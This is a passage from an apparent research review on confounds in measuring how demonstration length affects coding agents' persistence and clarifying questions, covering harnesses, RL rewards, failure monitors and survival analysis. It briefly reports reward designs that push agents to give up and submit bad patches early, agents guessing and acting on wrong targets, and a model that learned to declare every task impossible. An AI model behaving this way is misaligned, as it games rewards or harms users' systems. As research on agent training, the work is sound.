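In the matched comparisons, using different demonstrations changed the length of students' runs by about 10 to 20%. Other causes can easily produce differences that large. One change to a harness cut a model's typical run to an eighth of its length. A common way of averaging can also make an agent that works longer appear to stop sooner.

### The harness

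In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness in which they could change one component and keep the rest fixed. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from Mistral, with a cap of 300 turns. The models' weights never changed, so training can't explain any difference in how the same model behaved under different settings.

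One component was planning. The harness prompts the agent to write a plan before it acts, gives it a tool for updating the plan, and shows it the current version on every later turn. The table gives results on SWE-bench Verified with and without planning.

| Model | Median turns with planning | Median turns without | Solved with planning | Solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 40 | 5 | 25.2% | 13.6% |
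| Nemotron-3 550B | 74 | 108 | 65.8% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 53 | 68 | 68.6% | 69.0% |

Without planning, the smallest model ended 69% of its runs before editing any file, compared with 28% with planning. This looks like severe premature stopping, but changing the instructions removed much of it. The two stronger models worked longer without planning, mostly because they checked more after their edits. They solved slightly more tasks, but neither gain was statistically significant. The middle-sized Nemotron's run lengths hardly changed.

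The tools an agent has also affect how long it runs. When Fan and colleagues removed the special tools for reading, searching and editing files and left only the command line, the smallest model's average run on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell from 71 turns to 15, and 66% of its runs ended when it called a tool that no longer existed. The largest model's median run fell from 47 actions to 31, but its success rate rose from 45% to 51%, probably because it could combine several operations in one command. On SWE-bench Verified, its edits to files it had already edited fell from 4.6 to 1.5 per task after the same change. Counts of repeated edits are therefore a poor way to compare how much agents revise their work under different harnesses.

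A third component handles histories that outgrow the context window. With a 32,000-token window and no method for shortening the history, an average of 79% of SWE-bench runs overflowed across the models, and the median run lasted 20 to 30 turns. Removing old tool output or summarising old turns raised the median to between 50 and 180 turns. A researcher who tested students without such a method could mistake overflow for early stopping.

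Adding a single tool can change how often agents reach the step cap. In paired tests of eight models, *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) counted 1,454 runs that reached the cap without the tool and 285 with it. The tests included obstacles that the agent could not remove and restrictions on what it could verify. When verification is restricted, the paper notes, further work on the code may still be useful, so fewer turns are not always better.

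The basic control is to give every student the same prompt, tools, context management and step cap. But planning lengthened one model's runs and shortened another's, so a difference between two students may also depend on the harness. Repeating the comparison in a second harness would test this. The harness also limits which outcomes are possible, since an agent that can't message the user has an ask rate of zero.

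### Reinforcement learning on software tasks

Reinforcement learning can lengthen or shorten an agent's runs depending on what it rewards. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B with several reward methods and allowed up to 200 turns per run. The simplest method, GRPO, scores each attempt by comparing its result with those of other attempts at the same task, and does not distinguish useful actions from wasted ones within an attempt.

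SWE-MILE also credits individual actions. An action gains credit when it reveals a relevant file for the first time or makes a failing test pass, and loses credit when it breaks a passing test. In the calendar run, the edit in turn 4 would gain credit for fixing the January test and lose some for breaking the February one. The repair in turn 7 would regain the lost credit.

| Training | Solved, SWE-bench Verified | Turns per run | Tokens written per run |
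|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 79.6 | 47,400 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 29,400 |
| SWE-TRACE rewards | 60.5% | 117.3 | 32,300 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 25,800 |

GRPO increased the average number of turns per run by 43% but cut the text the agent wrote by 38%. SWE-MILE solved more tasks with almost no change in turn count. The SWE-TRACE row uses a reimplementation of that method's rewards, not the shortened demonstrations described earlier.

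During training, turn counts grew in the middle and later stages under all four reward settings that Cui and colleagues tracked, mainly because later batches contained more hard tasks. The training system set aside tasks on which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and gave the hard ones more chances to return later. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose tasks stayed the same throughout, turn counts gradually fell under the full method, SWE-MILE, but kept rising when only the final result earned a reward.

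The two versions also differ in how they treat runs that pass the tests but hit the turn or context limit. SWE-MILE multiplies their reward by the share of the run that had elapsed when the tests first passed, so an agent that fixes the bug by turn 50 and continues to turn 200 earns 0.25 instead of 1. The version that rewards only the final result gives all such runs 0.6. Some of SWE-MILE's advantage in run length may come from this direct penalty for continuing after the tests pass.

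An explicit length penalty can create an incentive to give up. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and added the following term for any run whose length n reached a threshold L:

penalty = (L − n) / (T − L)

Here T is the maximum number of turns. With invented values of L = 60 and T = 80, a 70-turn run loses 0.5 and an 80-turn run loses 1. Success on the last turn then earns 0, the same as an immediate failure, and failure on the last turn earns −1, so an agent that expects to fail does better by submitting a bad patch early. Golubev and colleagues observe that even without the penalty, a reward based only on success encourages the agent to submit something, however unlikely it is to work.

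Partway through training, the researchers doubled the turn limit from 40 to 80, doubled the context window and removed tasks that the agent had solved reliably or never solved. The success rate then rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. Because they made these changes together, the rise can't be attributed to the longer runs.

Shorter training runs did not produce better agents in an experiment by Tang, Tao and colleagues (*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, 2026). They also used Qwen3.5-9B and GRPO, but gave some copies of the model written guidance during training. One kind of guidance named the file, the function and the change to make, while another explained the principle behind a repair without naming any code. The researchers removed all guidance before testing.

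| Guidance during training | Turns per training run | Solved in testing, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 47.8% |
| Near-complete answer | 34.2 | 45.4% |
| Principle of the repair | 47.8 | 52.2% |

The agent that had received near-complete answers had the shortest runs in training and did worst in testing. Tang and colleagues suggest that the answers let it skip finding the relevant code in training, which it then had to do alone in the test. It scored clearly lower on this benchmark than the agent trained on principles, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 to 9.9 percentage points for the gap. However, the researchers trained each agent only once, and the interval covers variation between test tasks but not how much the results would vary if the agents were retrained. The turn counts also come from training, which capped runs at 60 turns, while the test allowed 150.

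Reinforcement learning can also weaken the habit of testing, which is important for persistence. In the same study, agents ran 44 to 57% fewer tests per run at the start of their second pass through the tasks than at the start of the first. This happened even when the harness included a testing tool and reminders to use it. A student that had learned careful checking from long demonstrations could therefore lose some of that habit in later training. The best control is to compare students before reinforcement learning, then give them all the same reinforcement learning and compare them again on fixed tasks.

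### Training a model to recognise when to stop

Some developers shorten runs by training a model to predict failure. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) left the agent unchanged and trained small models to monitor it. At turn 5 and every third turn after that, the monitor reads the three most recent actions and their results. If the estimated chance of failure is high enough, the monitor ends the run.

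The researchers applied this rule to complete recorded runs, so they knew how each run turned out. On 425 SWE-bench Verified runs by GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor would have ended nine, three of which succeeded. On 213 SWE-bench Pro runs by the same model, it would have ended 70, of which 40 succeeded. One possible reason for the difference is that successful runs were longer on Pro, with a median of 16 turns compared with 13 on Verified, which gave the monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

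Such a monitor makes an agent look less persistent without changing the agent itself. It checks longer runs more times, so it could also hide part of the difference between a student that works for a long time and one that stops early.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, tested whether agents can recognise failure themselves. They replayed recorded runs one turn at a time, each time asking the same model how much more of its budget it would need, or whether success had become impossible. On runs that eventually failed, models still considered success possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Ending each run when the model first answered "impossible" would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

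SFT trained this judgement easily, raising Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting success or failure in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, from 25.5% to about 90%. Reinforcement learning without SFT failed, sometimes because the model declared every task impossible. The trained model only made predictions about recorded runs, so the experiment does not show that training would change how the model itself acts. Still, such examples in a training mixture could change when an agent stops, regardless of how long its demonstrations are. A study of demonstration length should leave out these examples and monitors, or use the same ones for every student.

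### Task difficulty

As in some of the comparisons above, a student trained on long demonstrations may do better because they came from harder tasks, not because they were long.

*Continue or Restart?* (2026) analysed large collections of coding runs with repeated attempts at the same tasks, including 67,074 runs on 6,306 tasks in one setting. It used the intraclass correlation to measure how closely attempts at the same task agreed in success or failure, from 0 (no more than attempts at different tasks) to 1 (completely). The correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82 across four settings, so most of the variation in success lies between tasks. These figures do not measure run length, but failed runs tend to be longer, so a different mix of tasks can also change the average length.

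As a control, a study should use the same training tasks for the long and short demonstrations and compare students task by task in the evaluation. If it examines runs in progress, it should also compare only those that have reached the same point. *Continue or Restart?* does this by choosing a fixed number of tokens and including only runs longer than that.

### Teacher identity

Models differ greatly in how many turns they take. On SWE-bench, Lin and colleagues found an average of 12 turns for Claude Opus 4.7, 37 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63 for Qwen3-235B. Claude solved 72% of the tasks and Qwen 33%, so some of the gap comes from Qwen's failures. But switching the teacher from Claude to Qwen could still make demonstrations much longer, along with introducing the differences in working style described earlier.

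Taking both sets from one teacher removes these differences, but the longer runs may still differ in content, as they did in the matched comparisons.

### Amount of training text

Longer demonstrations contain more text, so researchers cannot fully separate the effect of length from the effect of additional training data. Suppose one set has 1,000 demonstrations of 20 turns and another has 1,000 of 60 turns. The second set has three times as many turns. A researcher could equalise the turns by keeping only 333 of the long demonstrations, but that set would then have a third as many tasks and endings as the short one.

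A comparison using equal numbers of demonstrations is biased towards the long set, which has more text. Matching the amount of text instead biases the comparison towards the short set, which has more variety. If the long set produces more persistent agents in both comparisons, neither the amount of text nor the variety is a likely explanation.

The number of passes through the data also needs to match. In the Sokoban experiment, longer SFT made the model predict success less often and recognise impossible cases better. If that carried over to a model's own runs, more training could make it give up sooner, even if the data stayed the same.

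### The student's earlier training

Student models' runs differ in length even before they train on demonstrations. Qwen3.5-9B averaged about 80 turns on SWE-bench Verified before any of Cui and colleagues' training, while the model later trained on SWE-Gym's demonstrations averaged about 25 in a different harness. Demonstrations of 50 turns might therefore shorten the first model's runs and lengthen the second's.

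SFT can also improve an agent in ways unrelated to the teacher's habits. The 72-billion-parameter model that Golubev and colleagues used solved only 11% of SWE-bench Verified at first, mainly because it wrote commands in the wrong format. They fine-tuned it on its own successful runs, with no separate teacher, and left badly formatted turns out of the loss. Its success rate rose to 20%. If a student makes many formatting errors before SFT, demonstrations of any length could change how long it works.

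A student trained on its own successful runs would therefore be a better baseline than an untrained one. Repeating the experiment with some base models whose runs are short before training and others whose runs are long would show whether the demonstrations move both towards the same length.

### Counting runs that never finished

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts, each capped at 40 turns. Seven finish after 8, 10, 12, 15, 18, 22 and 30 turns, and the cap stops the other three. The finished runs average 16.4 turns. Counting the stopped runs as 40 turns each raises the average to 23.5. Without the cap, the average would be at least 23.5, because the stopped runs would have continued.

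Statisticians call such runs censored, meaning the observer knows that a run lasted at least 40 turns but not how long it would have lasted. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026), a study of how long lines of code remain in a project, warns that treating censored cases as finished makes lifetimes look too short. Leaving them out can be worse, since it removes the longest runs.

It can even reverse a comparison. For example, training might make the agent more persistent, so that the runs of 22 and 30 turns now continue to the cap.

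| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Finished runs | 7 | 5 |
| Average of finished runs | 16.4 turns | 12.6 turns |
| Average with stopped runs counted as 40 | 23.5 turns | 26.3 turns |
| Share of runs still going after turn 30 | 30% | 50% |

Counting only finished runs makes the more persistent agent seem to stop sooner. Averages over successful runs can mislead in the same way, because long runs are more likely to fail or reach the cap. Filtering training data for success creates a similar bias.

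Tang and colleagues' training runs averaged 52 turns under a cap of 60, so at least 60% of them must have lasted more than 40 turns. Many probably came close to the cap, and without it the average could be much higher.

A survival curve avoids these problems by showing the share of runs still going after each turn. In the example before training, the curve starts at 100%, falls to 90% after turn 8, reaches 30% after turn 30 and ends at turn 40, where the data end. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, also uses runs that are cut off at different times. If the run that finished after 22 turns had instead crashed after 20, it would count as active up to turn 20 and then leave the calculation. Four runs would remain at turn 30, and one of them finishes then, so the curve would fall by a quarter, from 50% to 37.5%.

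Researchers have already applied this method to agents. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured the step at which an agent first made a claim that ended its run, treating runs that reached step 20 without one as censored. Besides survival curves, it fitted a model of the hazard h(t), the probability that an agent stops at step t if it has not stopped before:

log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx

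The values αₜ let stopping be more common at some steps than at others. The full model has several x terms for the experimental conditions and the model family. For demonstration length, x could be 1 for students trained on long demonstrations and 0 for the others. A β of −0.7 would then mean long demonstrations roughly halve the odds of stopping at each step. The study also reports the area under the survival curve up to the limit, which is the average run length when capped runs are counted as ending at the limit. In the ten-run example, this is 23.5 turns.

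A fixed cap suits this method because it affects every long run equally. Context overflow is more likely to end runs that produce a lot of output, and failure monitors are more likely to end runs that seem to be going badly, so neither suits the method. Researchers should record both kinds of ending separately from runs the agent decides to finish.

### Loops and failed runs

A survival curve does not show whether an agent is doing useful work or repeating itself. Suppose an agent takes 20 turns on every task it solves and gets stuck in a loop until turn 100 on every task it fails. If it solves 60% of the tasks, its average run is 52 turns. If it solves 50%, the average is 60. The average run is 15% longer because the agent failed more often, and this increase is as large as the differences between students in the matched comparisons.

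As in the training datasets, failed runs are often longer. During Tang and colleagues' GRPO training without guidance, failed runs contained 42% more tokens than successful ones. Liang, Ma and colleagues found that failed runs were longer for both agents they tested, on both benchmarks. But when they compared points in different runs at which the agents had spent similar amounts, the number of turns taken predicted failure about as well as chance, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53 where 0.5 is chance. This fits the idea that agents take more turns because they are failing, rather than the reverse.

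How much a loop adds to the average run length depends on the harness. Fan and colleagues' harness sends a reminder after five identical tool calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. Without such a rule, the same loop could continue to the cap.

Discarding very long runs during training can make looping more common. Golubev and colleagues warn that in their setting these runs often contain loops, so reinforcement learning without them never penalises looping. Keeping them in the training data avoids this. When evaluating agents, researchers should count repeated actions and report solved, failed and capped runs separately. They should also compare students on tasks that both solve and on tasks that both fail.

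The table lists the direction in which each confound is likely to distort the apparent effect of longer demonstrations.

| Confound | Direction of bias | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Either way, depending on the model | Use one harness for all students, then repeat in a second |
| Context overflow | Hides longer runs | Use a large window or shorten old history in the same way for all |
| Reinforcement learning | Either way, depending on the reward | Compare before it, and again after identical training |
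| Failure monitor or training to stop | Shortens runs and can hide a difference | Leave it out or use the same one for all |
| Harder tasks in the long set | Overstates the benefit of length | Use the same training tasks and compare test results by task |
| Different teachers | Either way | Use one teacher for both sets and compare their content |
| More text in the long set | Overstates the benefit of length | Match the number of demonstrations, then the amount of text |
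| Student's earlier training | Either way, depending on its original run length | Use several base models and a baseline trained on its own runs |
| Step cap | Understates increases in run length | Use the same high cap and survival curves |
| Counting only finished or successful runs | Understates increases and can reverse them | Include every run and mark those cut off |
| Loops and failures | Overstates persistence | Count repeated actions and separate runs by outcome |

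## Whether longer demonstrations make agents ask clarifying questions

Longer demonstrations could teach an agent to keep working, because the extra turns show a teacher doing so. They don't teach it to ask the user questions in the same way, because open software and terminal demonstrations generally include no user after the opening request. The extra turns add commands and test results but no questions. Agents do learn to ask when researchers train them on questions directly, and the training examples can be very short.

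### Demonstrations without a user

Suppose the bug report in the calendar example says only "the calendar is wrong". A teacher that can't ask which month is wrong reads the code, guesses the most likely fault and fixes it. In SFT, the student learns to guess too, which makes it less likely to ask.

Later turns in a demonstration matter little for the ask rate, which counts only questions the agent asks before it acts. Dang and colleagues cut the same trajectories at four lengths, so all four student models were trained on much the same opening turns. The trajectories didn't include a user, but even if they had, the longer cuts would have added few examples of when to ask at the start.

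Success filters make questions even rarer. If a teacher asks a question in a harness with no user, it gets no reply, the task stays unfinished, and the filter drops the run. The tasks also give little reason to ask. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) points out that standard software benchmarks supply the full specification at the start. *AmbiBench* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven earlier benchmarks for agents that operate phone apps. Five had no simulated user, one used preset replies, and one had a language model play the user.

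Longer demonstrations might still indirectly lead agents to ask clarifying questions more often, if agents learned the care shown in them and applied it to unclear requests. No study of software or terminal agents seems to have varied the length of demonstrations and measured how often the trained agents ask.

The nearest experiment is in *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), which fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer questions over several turns. The researchers had GPT-4o continue existing training dialogues, and varied both the number of turns it added and the share of those turns that ask for clarification. This design can separate length from content, as a test of the hypothesis should. But in question answering, asking is one of the few things a model can do, whereas a coding agent can always open another file instead.

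### How often agents ask now

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested agents on 69 kinds of software operations task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, varying how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target and how much damage a mistake could do. The environment and the correct action stayed the same across versions. The table shows how often each agent asked a question without acting, and how often it acted on something the user had not meant.

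| Model | Harness | Asked | Acted on a wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 44.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCode | 38.3% | 15.8% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | Codex | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| Codex-5.1-mini | OpenCode | 10.5% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | OpenCode | 1.7% | 31.8% |

These percentages cover all 32 versions, one of which is fully explicit. Excluding that version would raise the ask rates by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

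Agents asked clarifying questions mainly when they could see what information was missing. They asked steadily more often as the target became less certain, since an agent that finds four old branches can ask which one the user means. Making the user's intention vaguer had a less regular effect. Haiku in Claude Code asked most often at the third of four levels of vagueness, in 63.1% of runs, and in 49.6% at the fourth. The potential for damage made little difference. How often agents ask therefore depends heavily on which kind of information a benchmark leaves out.

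Guessing usually went badly when the target was unclear. When the target was least certain, only 8.6% of the runs in which an agent acted ended safely and correctly, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named the target. But DeepSeek-v4, which almost never asked, had the highest share of safe successes across all runs (36.8%), because it acted in 83% of them. A developer who chose a teacher by its successes on tasks like these would pick the model that asks the fewest questions.

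*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested every combination of five models and four harnesses on 48 terminal and workflow tasks. Each task had one complete version and six in which the goal, the context or a constraint was ambiguous or missing. On the incomplete versions, agents in the NullClaw harness asked clarifying questions in 26.6% of runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

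The agents spent some of their extra effort looking for information the user could have given them. When the context was ambiguous, the average run used 181,000 tokens, compared with 107,000 when the instructions were complete, and the success rate fell from 76.5% to 27.8%. Huang, Li and colleagues suggest that agents spent the tokens finding and comparing possible data sources. Demonstrations made from such runs would be longer than usual and would teach student models to search when they should ask the user.

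Agents rarely asked questions when a task left out a constraint. They completed 77.5% of these tasks but broke an unstated rule each time. To estimate how agents would have done if their questions had been fully answered, the researchers replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with that agent's average result on the complete version of the task. This raised the success rate from zero to only 3.2%. Agents succeeded on about three-quarters of the complete versions, so they must have asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

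### The model or the harness?

The two studies disagree about whether the model or the harness has more effect on how often agents ask. Ji and colleagues consider asking to be mainly a trait of the model. Within OpenCode, switching models changed the ask rate by up to 36.6 points, while switching harnesses changed it by 6.2 points for Haiku and 21.3 for Codex-5.1-mini. In the study by Huang, Li and colleagues, average ask rates varied more between harnesses (a standard deviation of 7.4 points) than between models (3.9 points).

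NullClaw accounts for most of that difference, since the other three harnesses are within 2.2 points of one another. The choice of models may explain some of the rest. *AM-BENCH* included no Claude model, and two of its five models were versions of DeepSeek-v4, the model that hardly ever asked clarifying questions in the operations tasks. A different selection could have produced much more variation between models.

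With the same weights, Codex-5.1-mini asked clarifying questions three times as often in one harness as in the other. So a low ask rate doesn't prove that a model never learned to ask, and a short run under one harness doesn't prove that it learned to stop early. Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they didn't test this by adding or removing such a tool.

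Differences between models in the same harness probably come from training. But they are weak evidence about the effect of demonstration length, because Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek train their models differently in many other ways.

### Training agents on questions

If demonstrations without questions leave the ask rate low, the obvious remedy is to train on questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, trained Qwen3-4B to ask only when the answer would improve the result. They paused a conversation and continued it several times from the same point, sometimes after asking a particular question and sometimes letting the agent carry on as it liked. The value of the question is then

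value = average score after asking − average score without the added question

Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive could decide the choice, but asking which airline they prefer has no value because the answer can't affect it, even though it reveals something about the user. The researchers used the outcomes of these continuations to train the agent and a small model that predicts the value of each possible question. The trained agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero.

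On IN3, a test with both vague and clear instructions, the trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones. Across all instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model, to ask questions about software bugs. They removed information from real bug reports and had CLARITI write questions about each one. A simulated user with the complete report answered, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug. The coding agent was the same throughout, so better results had to come from better questions.

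CLARITI went through SFT on 3,000 examples and then reinforcement learning. The reward favoured questions that were specific to the bug, answerable by the user, not already answered in the report, and about the kinds of information most closely linked to success. The table compares SFT with the full method in both studies.

| Outcome | Baseline | SFT | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision on whether to ask (IN3) | 65.74% | 77.47% | 83.95% |
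| Missing details recovered (IN3) | 54.26% | 63.22% | 67.58% |
| Bugs fixed (CLARITI) | 22.4% | 24.2% | 36.8% |

The baseline on IN3 is the untrained model, and the baseline in the bug study is a coding agent that receives no answers. When given complete reports, the coding agent fixed 41.6% of the bugs.

SFT clearly improved the first student's decisions about when to ask. On IN3, it was the best alternative to CLEAT. Ordinary reinforcement learning left the share of right decisions almost unchanged at 66.05%. The advantage of the full CLEAT method over SFT is less certain, because the SFT result varied by about five points across three training runs.

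In the bug study, SFT helped the agent fix only four or five more of the 250 bugs. The SFT model asked 1.5 questions per report, often about things the report already stated, and relied on generic templates. Reinforcement learning doubled the number of questions to 3.0 and helped fix about 31 more bugs. Without the reward for answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions, but the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs. GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions, with about the same success as the full method (35.6%).

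Each SFT example for CLARITI is a single turn that pairs an incomplete report with a set of questions, so anything the model learned about asking at this stage came from short demonstrations. This is evidence against one part of the hypothesis, that short examples make agents less likely to ask questions. However, the model only had to write questions, whereas an agent that can also run commands has to choose between asking and acting.

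### Whether longer dialogues contain more questions

Longer demonstrations with a user in them may not contain many more clarifying questions, because most of the extra exchanges in real coding sessions seem to serve another purpose. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of such sessions, found that agents asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back against the agent's output in nearly half. A student trained on longer sessions of this kind would see many more corrections than questions. It might learn to revise its work when a user objects, but not to ask questions that would prevent the objection.

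Researchers can design simulated dialogues to contain more questions. *IntentRL* (2026) trained an agent to clarify what a user wants before researching and writing a report. Raising the maximum number of clarifying turns from 3 to 9 increased the share of the user's intentions that the agent uncovered from 14.24% to 27.49%, but the share of its questions that matched an intention fell from 43.33% to 36.44%. Raising the maximum again, to 12, uncovered little more, and the reports got worse. The researchers changed how long the agent could talk without changing the length of the dialogues it had trained on.

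Student models copy the opening questions of a dialogue better than the later ones. *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (2025) compared several ways of training an agent to question a user. Of the trained agents, the SFT agent had the shortest dialogues and learned the least from the user. It began well, but after the first few turns its questions were no more informative than an untrained model's.

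*IntentRL* found a similar weakness. Agents trained with SFT scored higher on question quality than those trained with reinforcement learning in tests on fixed material. In live dialogue, however, they scored lower on both uncovering intentions and report quality.

Compounding errors would produce both results, since a student's own early questions lead it away from the dialogues it trained on. Longer dialogues would provide more examples of late questions, but the student might still be unable to use those examples after asking its own early questions. Neither study varied the length of its SFT dialogues, so it is unclear whether longer ones would help.

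### Why the ask rate can mislead

An agent that asks about everything has a perfect ask rate, but its questions may be useless, and it will bother users who have already said what they want. On IN3, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that training methods with similar ask rates on vague instructions could differ substantially in how often they made the right decision overall. Their agent correctly judged 85.6% of the vague instructions and 83.95% of all instructions, so it must have done somewhat worse on the clear ones, asking when it didn't need to.

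Counting questions is no better. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, had Claude Opus 4.8 turn vague requests into database queries, with a simulated user available to answer questions. Each request in their main test had 3.6 known ambiguities on average. When they told the agent to ask ten questions, it asked about 9.5:

- 4.8 concerned a known ambiguity.
- 2.9 had an answer but did not matter to the query.
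- 1.8 had no answer that the user could give.

So at most about half the questions were useful. Since 4.8 is more than the number of ambiguities, some of the questions were probably redundant.

The extra questions still improved accuracy, which rose from 64.9% when the agent had to ask two questions to 88.9% when it had to ask ten. When the agent chose how many to ask, it got 74.3% right and addressed only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities. It stopped asking too early, much as the search agents in earlier sections stopped searching too early, and forcing it to continue helped in the same inefficient way.

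The agent also skipped questions it had already listed. When the researchers told it to write a list of questions first, it planned an average of 4.1 and asked 3.3. It often became confident after a few answers and wrote the query without asking the rest. The researchers then changed the harness so that the agent could not submit a query until it had asked or explicitly dropped each question on the list. This raised the share of ambiguities it addressed from 80.8% to 87.5%, with no further training. Some failures to ask are therefore failures to follow through on a plan, which has more to do with persistence than with recognising that a request is unclear.

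The quality of a model's questions also explains differences in success between models better than the number of questions does. *Claw-Eval* (2026) tested 13 models on 38 simulated consultations in which the user reveals important facts only gradually. The average number of exchanges had almost no correlation with success (0.07), while a rating of how well the agent aimed and ordered its questions had a correlation of 0.87. That rating partly reflects how well the conversation went, which may account for some of its correlation with success.

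### Simulated users may answer too readily

Almost all of these experiments use a language model as the user, and such users are easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ran the same 165 tool-use tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people. More capable models did not necessarily make more realistic users.

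If a simulated user always replies patiently and clearly, asking has little downside, so an agent trained with that user could learn to ask more than a person would tolerate, or to depend on answers that a person couldn't give. In CLARITI, a question counts as answerable if the complete bug report contains the answer, although the person who reported the bug may know less than the report contains, or more. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), training with simulated users nearly always relies on a role-playing model, and earlier research had not systematically studied how the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant.

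Some simulators are less accommodating. Sun and colleagues' simulator doesn't answer questions when the instructions are already complete, and tells the agent to decide for itself. *SWE-Together* (2026) bases its simulated users on real coding sessions, and human annotators could not reliably tell the resulting conversations from real ones. However, its simulator can't interrupt the agent mid-turn or edit files, and the benchmark includes few ambiguous or open-ended tasks, where questions matter most.

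In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to ask what a user wants in an image. They hid details from a full description and rewarded the assistant for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. When it could ask as many questions as there were hidden details, it recovered 78.2% of them, compared with 27.7% before training. When it could not ask any, training made no significant difference, so the improvement came from its questions rather than better guesses.

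Seventy-six people then used the assistant in 456 sessions, half of them with the untrained model. With the trained assistant, people got images closer to the ones they were trying to match, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. Skills learned from a simulated user can therefore carry over to people, at least in image generation.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether an agent will choose to ask questions. In training, the assistant had to ask a fixed number of questions unless the user stopped first, so it never practised deciding when to stop. In the sessions with people, it asked a question on every turn until the person chose to stop. When the researchers let it decide for itself with simulated users, it asked fewer questions, and the share of hidden details it recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. Training with simulated users who lost patience did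 not help it with impatient users.
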